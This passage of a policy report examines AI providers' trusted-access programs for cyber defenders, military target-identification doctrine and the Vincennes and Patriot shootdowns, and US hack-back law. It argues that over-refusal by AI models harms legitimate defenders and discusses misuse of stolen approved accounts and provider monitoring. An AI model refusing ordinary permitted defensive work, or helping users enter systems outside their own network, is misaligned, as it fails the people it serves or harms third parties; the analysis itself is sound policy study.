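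Security companies argue that these delays affect only defenders. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* points out that every refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand, and Forescout's *When a frontier AI model breaks the law, who is accountable* adds that attackers can switch models while defenders may have only one realistic option. Both companies sell security products, and Cisco is among the firms that can build OpenAI's models into theirs. Forescout is right that attackers can switch models, but some defenders can too, as Hugging Face did.

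### Small organizations

The basic tiers don't require much paperwork. An individual with a passport and a paid Claude subscription can apply for Defense Access, and the program itself is free. But small organizations often have no one who knows the program exists and has time to apply before something goes wrong.

The security conditions may be a bigger obstacle. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login for Defense Access and will no longer allow long-lived API keys. Organizations that haven't set up such protections are probably also among the easiest to break into, so the conditions will exclude some of the defenders most likely to need help. But dropping the conditions would be risky, because a stolen key to a model with fewer restrictions is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary key.

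A missing approval is therefore very weak evidence about the person asking. By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces, a tiny fraction of those with a network to defend. Treating everyone else as a likely attacker would mean refusing help to many legitimate defenders.

Both companies have responded with money and direct help. OpenAI has committed $1 billion, mostly in subsidized access and training, to defenders with few resources, starting with US water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks and nonprofits. It wants them to use the support within about six months because it believes AI can give defenders an advantage only for a brief period (OpenAI, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). Anthropic (2026) sends engineers as well as models to the people defending power grids, water systems and transport networks, and it scans open-source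 projects for free.

Most of this help is for finding weaknesses before an attack. The most promising part for incident response is OpenAI's pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which passes on warnings to thousands of public bodies, including schools, hospitals and police forces, and helps them respond to attacks. The pilot gives Daybreak access, training and practical help to an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders.

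An organization like MS-ISAC already knows its members, so it could confirm within minutes that someone asking for help during an attack on a town's network worked for the town. An AI provider would have to start from an ID and a registration number. OpenAI hasn't announced any such arrangement. For now, the pilot covers a small part of the membership, and private companies would need another organization to vouch for them.

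Another way to reach small organizations is to give them the model's results without access to the model itself. Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest, because users can steer the model toward harm. A security product that runs the model in the background and returns only a patch or an alert gives malicious users much less opportunity to misuse it. Anthropic already lets business customers scan their own code with Mythos in this way, and it accepts applications from companies that want to build defensive products on Defense Access.

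For a victim without approval to use a restricted model, a product already installed on the network may be the only quick way to use one. But the product can do only what its makers planned for, and investigators tend to need answers to questions nobody expected.

### Private companies and governments as gatekeepers

Trusted access also gives providers power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Providers can sell their most powerful models to selected customers and withhold them from everyone else, so a restriction that looks cautious can also be profitable. A security company that Anthropic rejects has to reapply to Anthropic, and may meanwhile have to compete against rivals with better tools.

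The US government has also helped decide who can use these models. In June, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, but said government approval should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5. The government then restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

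Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described this as a shift of power from the companies to the government. An elected government arguably has a better claim to make such decisions than a company that sells the models, but it may make them with little public scrutiny. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics and into national security.

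Defenders outside the United States have the most reason to worry about losing access to a model. A hospital in another country could lose one it relies on because of a US government order, as Fable 5's customers did in June. Open-weight models reduce this risk somewhat, since no company or government can withdraw a copy that a hospital has already downloaded.

### Stolen and misused accounts

Once a provider has approved an account, anyone who controls it gets the access that came with approval. The OpenCode breach shows that a thief could obtain a customer's key without deceiving the provider. Replacing keys every seven days limits the damage, but a week is a long time when the strongest models can get through a simulated network in hours. Anthropic's decision to stop allowing such keys is therefore reasonable, even though it will make joining harder.

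The risk of theft is highest during an attack. An intruder who collects credentials, as Hugging Face's did, might find a responder's key to a model with fewer safeguards. The companies' login requirements make it harder to take over an account from outside, but they give less protection if the attacker already controls the computer the responder is logged in on.

People inside an approved organization can misuse access too. Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control* that a company isn't necessarily ready to use a model safely just because the provider admitted it. On Anthropic's Team plans, for example, Defense Access applies to every user, whether or not they do security work. Anthropic's Enterprise plans let administrators assign access by role. OpenAI advises companies to leave Daybreak off for most staff and turn it on only for those who need it.

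An attacker with a real company is the hardest applicant to catch. A state-backed group could register a testing firm, hire certified staff and wait a year. Identity checks, like judging one request at a time, therefore work best against amateurs.

Monitoring is the main protection against such a group, and it works better when the provider knows who is behind each account. During the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Banned accounts would have been much harder to replace if the group had needed a registered company and a real person's passport for each one.

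## What military doctrine says about identifying targets and authorizing force

Air defense crews have long faced a problem like the provider's. They have to decide quickly whether to fire on a contact they haven't identified. If they fire, they may kill civilians or their own side, and if they hold back, an attacker may get through and kill people. The US military has detailed rules for these decisions, and official inquiries have reconstructed several cases in which the decisions went wrong.

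### Combat identification

A radar can show how high and how fast an aircraft is flying, but not who is in it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) defines combat identification as characterizing a detected object accurately enough "to support an engagement decision," so the accuracy a crew needs depends on what it is about to do. Steering other traffic around an unknown aircraft takes less certainty than shooting at it. The Joint Chiefs replaced this edition in April 2023 but changed only one word of the definition, from "attaining" to "achieving," according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

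Crews use a logic tree to classify each contact in categories such as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. They track the contact while it stays in the area and can reclassify it when the evidence changes. A crew without evidence can classify a contact as unknown, so it doesn't have to guess between friend and enemy.

Crews can identify an aircraft positively, from physical evidence such as seeing it, knowing where it took off or receiving the right electronic reply, or procedurally, by checking whether it follows the routes, heights and times that commanders have set. They assume that an aircraft following these rules is friendly, and may assume that one breaking them is hostile if nothing else identifies it. Procedural identification is quick but weaker, because an enemy aircraft can follow a set route and a friendly one can stray from it. Crews sometimes give one aircraft's identity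 to others flying in formation with it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff compare this to "guilt by association" and warn that it can protect enemy aircraft as well as endanger friendly ones.

The best-known electronic method is identification friend or foe (IFF). The crew's equipment sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies. Allied military aircraft can reply in an encrypted mode that an enemy can't easily imitate, so a correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is much weaker evidence. It can't prove that the aircraft is hostile, because it may be a civilian plane without the military equipment, or a friendly one with a broken transponder or the wrong code.

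Commanders have to balance their confidence in the identification against the risk of getting it wrong. If many aircraft and cruise missiles attack at once, possibly carrying weapons of mass destruction, the Joint Chiefs accept that a commander may need to use weaker identification methods and run a greater risk of hitting friendly forces, because a single missed attacker could do so much damage.

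The publication gives no formula for how sure a crew must be before firing, but the reasoning resembles that in the first section. Let q be the probability that the contact is hostile, F the harm from shooting down a friend or a civilian, and L the harm from letting an attacker through. Firing does less expected harm than waiting when q is greater than F / (F + L). If the two harms are equal, the crew should be more than 50% sure before firing. If letting an attacker through would be nine times as harmful as shooting down a friend or a civilian, the crew need only be more than 10% sure.

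### Authority to identify and authority to fire

US air defense separates the authority to identify an aircraft from the authority to fire on it. A commander with identification authority can declare an aircraft hostile. Commit authority allows a commander to prepare for an engagement, for example by sending a fighter to intercept or telling a missile unit to track the target. Firing also requires engagement authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat committing and firing as separate decisions even when one unit has the authority for both. A senior commander may let junior units prepare for engagements but keep the decision to fire, so that a junior officer can't escalate a conflict by accident.

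Commanders delegate the decision to fire further down for some targets than for others. In the Joint Chiefs' example, the smallest short-range units may decide to fire at cruise missiles and drones, while decisions about enemy aircraft normally stay with a sector commander or someone higher. The publication doesn't explain the difference, but a missile leaves units less time to ask for permission and has nobody on board.

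Commanders also set a weapons control status in advance, which determines what units may do about contacts they can't identify.

| Status | What units may fire at | An unknown contact |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything they have not positively identified as friendly | They may fire |
| Weapons tight (the normal status) | Only contacts they have identified as hostile | They may not fire |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defense or on a superior's order | They may not fire |

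A commander can set different statuses for different weapons and areas at the same time, such as weapons free around a key government site and weapons tight everywhere else. A unit directly threatened by a missile may normally fire at it under any status.

A separate scale rates the likelihood of an attack as white (improbable), yellow (probable), or red (imminent or under way). The Joint Chiefs advise that a change of color should not automatically trigger a specific action. An attack is a reason to reconsider the weapons control status, but someone with authority still has to change it.

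If a unit loses contact with headquarters, its commander takes full responsibility for firing but is still bound by the existing rules, the current weapons status and any earlier orders.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the event largely from the data tapes of the ship's Aegis combat system.

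The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport where Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters. Intelligence had warned of a possible attack around the July 4 weekend. The airliner flew toward the ship and didn't answer its radio warnings. The crew first labeled it "unidentified assumed hostile" and then identified it as an F-14 after a misleading electronic signal.

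| What the crew reported | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| The aircraft was sending a military code linked to Iranian F-14s | It sent a civilian code throughout the flight |
| It was descending toward the ship | It climbed continuously until the missiles hit |
| It was moving into a position to attack | It was in its assigned airway, about 3.4 nautical miles from the center line |

The F-14 signal was a real code that an operator attributed to the wrong plane. The operator had set the IFF equipment to read replies from the area around the airport and left it on that area for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals farther than normal, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code.

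The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the operator's screen would have shown the aircraft climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment" as the cause, in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the correct altitude on a console in front of him, but passed on the false report without checking it.

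About seven minutes passed between the ship's first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers knew of the possible threat for just under four of those minutes and spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. He had planned to fire when the airliner was 20 nautical miles away, but he showed some restraint and waited. The missiles hit it about eight miles from the ship.

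Rogers had also asked his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, for permission. Less agreed, but told him to warn the aircraft first. This second check by a separate authority added little because Less had no usable live data link and had to rely on the Vincennes's report that an F-14 was approaching. A second decision-maker working from the same false report is likely to make the same mistake.

The crew also discounted most of the evidence that the aircraft was civilian. An attacker could send a civilian code or hide in a civilian air corridor. The aircraft was emitting no radar signals, but an F-14 could fly with its radar off. These points are all true, and Admiral William Crowe, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, made several of them in his review. With that evidence discounted, the airliner could do little to show it wasn't a threat except answer or turn away. The pilot probably wasn't listening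 to the emergency frequency, since he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centers. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. The investigators recommended rewording them to include the aircraft's code, position, altitude, course and speed, so that a pilot could tell the warning was meant for him.

Crowe thought the false F-14 identification hadn't changed the outcome. Without it, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile," and in his view Captain Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe wrote that Rogers could suspect a link to the gunboats "until proved otherwise. The proof never came." Once the ship's crew combined "unidentified" with "assumed hostile," the airliner's pilots had to prove within minutes that it was harmless, without knowing that anyone suspected it.

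The senior reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude report mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it would have settled the matter. Crist gave the air-defense adviser a non-punitive letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names the adviser as Commander Lustig. The inquiry found no negligence or culpable conduct and concluded that Rogers had acted within the rules of engagement.

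The inquiry's reconstruction is more convincing than its verdict. The tapes contradict what the ship's crew remembered, so the investigators weren't simply repeating the Navy's account. But the verdict came from the military's own chain of command, and the investigators didn't have the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage.

The investigators also judged that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data, which showed the correct altitude when the crew believed a wrong one. A year earlier, the Navy had suffered from the opposite mistake of not firing at a real threat, when an Iraqi aircraft struck the frigate USS Stark in error. Afterward, commanders received clearer permission to act before anyone shot at them. The Vincennes crew had the Stark in mind, and the investigators listed it among the reasons for the decision to fire.

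### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three crew members. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes the aircraft as one American and one British fighter. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

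The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, investigated Patriot's performance. Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles, and its batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. The batteries had no general mission against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against missiles that home in on radar. In the shootdowns, they classified the friendly aircraft as attacking missiles.

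The Board found that the encrypted IFF mode had "performed very poorly." Training exercises had already exposed the problem, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries also received too little information from other radars and aircraft, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The batteries ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

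That design made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow. In Iraq, however, there were nine missile engagements in 30 days and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The Board put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to one. Up to 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen eventually.

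A missing IFF answer is poor evidence that a contact is hostile when friendly flights far outnumber enemy missiles. If IFF failed on only one coalition flight in 1,000, 41 friendly flights would lack a correct answer, compared with nine enemy missiles. About four in five of the contacts without a correct answer would therefore be friendly. The failure rate is hypothetical, though the number of flights is real. The same arithmetic makes a classifier block more defenders than attackers when attackers are rare.

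The Board recommended repairing the IFF system, setting up safe return routes for aircraft, sharing more information between systems and giving operators more control. It could not determine the exact causes of each incident, because the data were often insufficient. The public document is only a summary of a classified report, so outsiders can't check how much each failure contributed.

More human control would probably have helped in Iraq, where Patriot operators trusted a machine that was wrong. It did not prevent the error on the Vincennes, where the crew trusted mistaken colleagues over accurate data. In both cases, the person who could have stopped the launch needed a separate source of information and enough time to use it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still allow automatic identification when there are too many contacts for people to handle, but warn that it can cause attacks on friendly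 forces and civilians.

### The standing rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are orders that set when, against whom and on whose authority units may use force. They matter most when a unit can't reach its superiors. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for US military lawyers, describes them as a way to pass guidance from the President down to units, control the change from peace to combat, and help commanders plan.

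The basic US rules on the use of force are in a 2005 instruction, CJCSI 3121.01B. The Secretary of Defense approves the rules and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. Commanders at every level can write further rules for their own missions, but these must comply with the law and with their superiors' rules.

Outside a declared conflict, a unit can use force in self-defense against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property they have orders to protect. It also includes force that directly prevents US forces from doing their work. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, so a unit doesn't have to wait to be attacked. "Imminent" doesn't necessarily mean immediate, which leaves commanders considerable room for judgment.

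A hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent meets the requirement of necessity. Under proportionality, units may use enough force to end the threat decisively, even if that is more than the attacker used, but the nature, duration and scope of that force should not exceed what the situation requires. If there is time, they should first try to calm the situation, for example by warning the other side.

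Unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their units. Higher authorities make other decisions. If a higher authority declares an enemy force hostile, troops may attack its members without waiting for each one to act threateningly, but they must still identify a target as part of that force. Crossing a national border also requires specific permission, which a commander may receive in advance.

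The rules can fail because judging hostile intent means predicting what someone will do. Rogers got that judgment wrong while complying with the rules then in force. Clear rules can establish who decides and by what standard, but the decision can still be wrong if that person lacks the facts.

### Internal measures and response actions

The military applies the same concern with authority to its computer networks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (Joint Publication 3-12, 2018) divides defensive operations into internal defensive measures and response actions.

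Internal defensive measures take place within the network or part of cyberspace that the unit has orders to defend. They can be quite aggressive. A team may hunt for intruders, remove their malware, block their traffic and cut off infected machines. Most incident response work would fall into this category.

Response actions are defensive actions taken outside the defended network without the permission of the affected system's owner. Disabling an attacker's command-and-control server would usually be one. Some could cause enough damage to count as a use of force, so response actions need a properly coordinated military order, with attention to their scope and the rules of engagement. A team's authority to shut down machines on its own network may not extend to machines outside it.

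Whether an action is internal work or a response action depends on where it takes place and whose permission the team has, not on whether the team's motive is good. Both can come up in a single incident. Blocking an attacker's address at the firewall is internal work, but logging in to the machine at that address with a password found in a log would be a response action, even though it takes little technical effort.

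Even the military needs political approval for some operations abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) describes a provision of the 2019 defense authorization act that allows the Defense Department to take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" in response to an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" against the United States. A single break-in at a company would not obviously qualify, and the provision gives the company no authority to take such action.

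### Lessons for refusals

The Joint Chiefs of Staff extended the rules about authority to computer networks, and the Defense Science Board drew the lesson about automation from the Patriot shootdowns. None of these publications discusses AI models that refuse requests, so the comparisons with refusals that follow are this report's inferences.

The most useful point is that "unknown" doesn't mean "hostile." A policy that treats every user without proof of identity as an attacker resembles the label on the Vincennes's screens. If the model also discounts every reassuring detail because an attacker could fake it, innocent users will struggle to show that they are innocent.

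A model can still refuse some requests from an unknown user. Under weapons tight, a crew doesn't shoot at an unidentified aircraft, but it doesn't let the aircraft land at a military base either. A model can likewise explain a suspicious command to a stranger but withhold a working exploit. Suspending an account is closer to shooting, because it can cut off a whole team, so it should require stronger evidence of wrongdoing than refusing one request.

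Trusted access works somewhat like identification friend or foe (IFF), since approval helps confirm that a user is a defender, but a user without approval isn't necessarily an attacker. A provider that relies on these checks has to test them regularly. The military went to war with its encrypted IFF mode even though it knew from exercises that the mode was unreliable.

The certainty a model needs should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A model should need little evidence of good intent before it explains a log, more before it writes a script that disables accounts, and much more before it helps someone enter a computer outside their own network. Commanders accept weaker identification during a mass attack, and a provider should likewise accept more risk when a refusal would do a defender more harm. But a provider should not accept more risk on every request made during an intrusion,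 because urgency makes help with reading a log more valuable but does not make new malware any safer.

The distinction between internal measures and response actions can help an AI model decide whether to assist, because it depends on whose machine an action would affect, which is more concrete than whether the user is good or bad. The distinction isn't enough by itself, since an intruder who has taken over a company's network can also do harm through internal actions, such as deleting the company's logs.

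Authority to disconnect a server or use a model with fewer safeguards should be in place before the attack. The air defense warning colors suggest that the words "we are under attack" could prompt a model to consider changing what it allows, but permission for that change should come from someone whose authority the provider has already checked.

The approval that Rogers received suggests that adding reviewers may not prevent a mistake if they all rely on the same information. If the second model that reviews OpenAI's paused answers reads only the same conversation, it may catch careless errors, but it can't tell whether the server belongs to the user. Checking the customer's account or calling someone at the company would add new evidence.

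### Where the comparison breaks down

Companies have no military right of self-defense. In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, Corn treats the standing rules of engagement as part of the state's public authority to use force. Soldiers act under that authority and answer to a chain of command, but a company that enters an attacker's server acts for itself, and domestic law on private defenders sets its limits. An AI provider can't give the company that authority by approving its request.

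A refusal also does much less harm than a missile. A user can rephrase the request, try another model or do the work by hand, but nobody could undo the shooting down of Flight 655. This is a reason to accept more mistaken refusals than mistaken shootings. But a provider decides whether to refuse far more often than a warship decides whether to fire, so even a small error rate can affect thousands of people, a few of whom may be in the middle of an attack.

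The safe default differs as well. An air defense crew that holds its fire when unsure leaves an innocent airliner unharmed, but a model that refuses when unsure harms an innocent responder by withholding help. A provider that copied the military's caution without noticing this difference would end up with the wrong policy.

Answering doesn't directly harm anyone either, since a person or another program still has to use the answer. If the answer is a complete tool, though, they may have very little left to do.

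Finally, a model has fewer ways than a military commander to check what it is told. The Vincennes's radar measured the airliner's altitude regardless of what the crew believed, and a commander with aircraft to spare can send a pilot to look at an unknown contact. A model in a chat window usually has no such independent source, and if the user is the attacker, the attacker has chosen everything the model reads. A model working as an agent inside the network can inspect some of the machines, but an intruder may already have changed what it finds there.

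## Where the law draws the line between defense and hacking back

A company under attack doesn't have the military's authority to act outside its own network, so ordinary criminal law limits its response. In the United States, two federal statutes matter most. One prohibits most unauthorized access to computers, and the other permits companies to defend their own.

### The two statutes

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), in title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. The law covers nearly any computer connected to the internet, including computers abroad whose use affects U.S. commerce. A first offense is punishable by up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or the information was worth more than $5,000.

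It is a separate offense to intentionally cause damage without authorization by sending a program or command. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. The offense doesn't require logging in to anything, so a victim who floods an attacker's server with traffic until it stops responding could commit it.

The CFAA contains no exception for self-defense. It exempts lawfully authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not by private companies, however good their motives. The owner of a computer that a company breaks into can also sue, but usually only if the owner's losses reach $5,000 within a year. Those losses include the cost of investigating the intrusion and assessing the damage. If an attacker hijacked a hospital's server and a company broke into that server in response, the hospital could probably reach $5,000 just by hiring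 someone to find out what had happened.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorizes companies to operate "defensive measures." The U.S. Code (2024) defines these as actions, devices or techniques, applied to an information system or its data, that detect, prevent or mitigate a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. The authorization, published on govinfo, allows a company to use such measures on its own systems "notwithstanding any other provision of law." The company may also use them on another organization's systems with that organization's written consent.

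The U.S. Code (2020) excludes from the definition any measure that "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially harms" a system or data belonging to someone who hasn't consented. The person who consents must have the authority to do so. The word "substantially" leaves room for small side effects on other people's machines, but any unauthorized access disqualifies a measure.

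The 2015 Act was in force in early December 2026 but close to expiring. Its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and Hunton's *congress extends cybersecurity information sharing act of 2015 through september 2026* describes the short extensions that followed, none of which changed the Act's definitions. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported another extension, to December 11. The White House asked Congress for a long-term renewal in May, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin will push for ‘long-term’ reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress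 to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defense bill, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

The Act never allowed hacking back, so the legal status of hacking back won't change if the Act lapses. But companies doing ordinary defensive work would again have to rely on exceptions in older laws when they monitor traffic on their own networks.

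### Decoys, tracking files and firewalls

A defender who watches an intruder on a decoy server rarely has a problem under the CFAA, because the defender owns the server and doesn't enter anyone else's computer. Federal wiretap law is more likely to be a problem, since it restricts intercepting communications, even a criminal's. It has exceptions for protecting one's own systems, and the 2015 Act more clearly permits monitoring them. The defender still has to make sure the intruder can't use the decoy to attack other people.

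Tracking files are harder to classify because they start on the defender's machine and end up on someone else's. In the simplest kind, opening the stolen document makes the thief's computer load an image from the defender's server, which records the network address and time of the request. Marketing emails use the same method. The defender has a good argument that this isn't unauthorized access, because the thief took the file, opened it, and used software that made the request.

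That argument gets weaker as the document does more. A document that searches the thief's disk or switches on the camera collects information from a computer without its owner's consent. A document that lets the defender log in remotely falls outside the 2015 Act's definition. The computer may also belong to another victim who doesn't know the document is there.

There is little case law on the files between these extremes. *Into the Gray Zone*, a report by a George Washington University task force, recommended that the Justice Department publish guidance on which active defense measures it considered legal and would not prosecute, and that Congress make sure the statutes didn't prohibit the milder ones. Nuala O'Connor, one of the task force's four co-chairs, wrote separately that she disagreed with parts of the report and that measures involving unauthorized access should remain illegal.

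Blocking an IP address at a firewall raises almost no legal problems, because a company can choose whose traffic it accepts. The block may cut off innocent people who share the address, but it doesn't access or alter their computers.

### Redirected traffic and court orders

Redirecting traffic can affect thousands of machines without anyone entering them. An infected computer often looks up a domain name to find its command-and-control server. Whoever controls that name can direct the computer to a harmless server instead, a technique called sinkholing.

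If malware contacts a domain name that nobody has registered, a defender can buy it. In May 2017, the British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered an unclaimed domain he had found in the code of the WannaCry ransomware. The domain turned out to be a kill switch, and registering it stopped much of the attack. The infected computers contacted his server automatically, so he didn't have to break into them. Sending those computers a command, even one to delete the malware, would have been legally riskier because it would have changed other people's machines without their permission.

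If the attacker has already registered the domain name, the defender needs a court order or help from the company that manages the domain. Microsoft has used court orders against botnets since 2010, starting with one called Waledac. It typically sues the unknown operators as "John Does" under the CFAA and trademark law, and asks a judge for a temporary order before the operators hear about the case. The judge can then order the companies that manage the domains to transfer them to Microsoft.

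A court's authority replaces the owner's consent, which makes a court order the main legal way for a private company to disrupt an attacker's infrastructure. But at the first hearing the judge usually hears only from the company asking for the order, and that company may have underestimated the side effects.

Microsoft did so in June 2014 with No-IP, a service run by the Nevada company Vitalwerks. No-IP gives stable internet names to computers whose addresses keep changing, such as home security cameras and small office servers. Criminals also used it, mainly for two malware families, Bladabindi and Jenxcat. Microsoft argued that Vitalwerks hadn't done enough to stop them, and a federal court in Nevada gave Microsoft control of 22 No-IP domains without hearing from Vitalwerks first.

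Microsoft had identified about 18,000 malicious names under those domains. It planned to block them and let all other traffic through, but its systems failed to pass the rest through. No-IP said about four million names stopped working, which would mean fewer than one in 200 of the affected names were malicious. Some customers lost their connections for days. Microsoft returned the domains that week and settled with Vitalwerks soon afterward. It accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly taken part in the crimes and said it regretted the inconvenience to customers.

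The seizure also hurt attackers. Kaspersky, a security company, estimated that it affected at least a quarter of the advanced hacking groups the company was tracking. But even with lawyers, months of preparation and a judge's approval, Microsoft cut off many innocent people. A small company acting within an hour and without a court order would probably know even less about who else depended on a server.

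### Retrieving data and disabling a server

Stolen files usually end up on a machine the thief has rented or hijacked. A victim who logs in to copy or delete them is accessing that machine without authorization, even if every file on it belongs to the victim.

The Justice Department's *Best Practices for Victim Response and Reporting of Cyber Incidents*, last revised in 2018, tells victims not to access, damage or impair another system that appears to be involved in an attack. "Regardless of motive, doing so is likely illegal," it says. It adds that many attacks come from compromised computers, so a victim who hacks back may harm another victim. An older manual from the department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section lists the exemption for law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but a private investigator doesn't qualify for it just by helping the police.

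Prosecutors have some discretion. In 2022, the Justice Department told them not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, which it defined as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way that avoids harm. A victim who enters a thief's server to recover files isn't looking for a flaw, so this policy offers little protection. Buying the files back is legally safer. In guidance from 2020, the department said it had not typically prosecuted companies for trying to buy their own stolen data, though paying a seller on a sanctions list can break the law.

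Disabling the attacker's server is the clearest case of hacking back. Deleting its files, crashing it or changing its settings without permission would count as damage under the CFAA. Even the military needs a properly authorized order for a response action like this.

A victim can often get the same result by contacting the company that hosts the server. The host owns the hardware and can usually suspend a customer who breaks its terms. A host may take minutes or days to act, and some ignore complaints because criminals are their main customers.

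The police can go further with a warrant. In April 2021, the FBI deleted attackers' backdoors from hundreds of American servers running Microsoft Exchange, an email program, without asking the owners first. A security company that did this on its own would probably have committed a crime on each server, even though the technical steps and the benefit to the owners would have been the same.

### Baker, Kerr and the hack-back bills

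Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, has long argued that the CFAA is less clear than this. In a 2012 online exchange published as *The Hackback Debate*, he pointed out that the statute never defines "authorization." He argued that because a company has rights in its own data, it may have some authority to follow that data onto a thief's computer.

Orin Kerr, a law professor and former computer-crime prosecutor, replied that authorization comes from the owner of the computer, not the owner of the data on it. Kerr's reading fits the statute better, since nearly all the offenses concern accessing or damaging a computer. Baker's reading would also be hard to limit. A film studio, for example, could claim some authority to search strangers' computers for pirated copies of its films because it owns the copyright in them. In 2002, Representative Howard Berman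 proposed a bill to protect copyright owners who disrupted file-sharing networks. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if owning the data already gave them permission.

Baker's policy argument is stronger than his legal one. The police can investigate only a small fraction of intrusions, and private security companies often know more about an attacker than the government does. If the law prevents those companies from using what they know, most attackers face no consequences.

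Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema tried to change the law with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Graves introduced in 2017 and again in 2019. The bill would have exempted the use of tracking files from prosecution, as long as the files didn't destroy data or open a way into the thief's computer. It would also have given victims of persistent intrusions a defense against criminal charges if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack or monitor the attacker's behavior.

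To use this defense, victims had to notify the FBI and wait for an acknowledgment before acting. They could not destroy other people's data, cause physical injury, or deliberately break into an intermediary's computer (one the attacker had hijacked). The defense didn't apply to civil lawsuits, so the innocent owner of a hijacked computer could still sue. Neither version became law.

The rule about intermediaries was well meant but hard to follow, because a server the attacker rents and one the attacker has hijacked can look identical from outside. The victim might have to break in to find out which it was, and if it was hijacked, the victim would already have entered an intermediary's machine.

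Ariel Levite and Wyatt Hoffman took a more cautious approach in their 2017 Carnegie Endowment report, *Private Sector Cyber Defense*. They compared the problem with piracy off Somalia, where shipping companies hired armed guards because navies couldn't protect every vessel. Governments, insurers and the industry gradually developed standards for the guards. Levite and Hoffman thought official principles and market pressure could similarly guide companies that offered limited active defense.

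The comparison supports limited measures better than it supports hacking back, which the two authors exclude from active defense. Ship guards defend their own vessel and can usually see who is approaching. Hacking back is more like following the pirates home and searching a village for the stolen cargo, which would need a very different justification.

### Would hacking back work?

Supporters of hacking back hope it would deter attackers, who now risk little beyond a failed attempt. Criminals might choose their victims more carefully if some victims could destroy their tools. But a criminal loses very little when a server is destroyed, especially a hijacked one. In October 2020, Microsoft and its partners attacked the infrastructure of the TrickBot botnet, again with court orders. Microsoft reported within days that it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified. The botnet's operators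 kept adding servers and continued to infect computers for more than a year.

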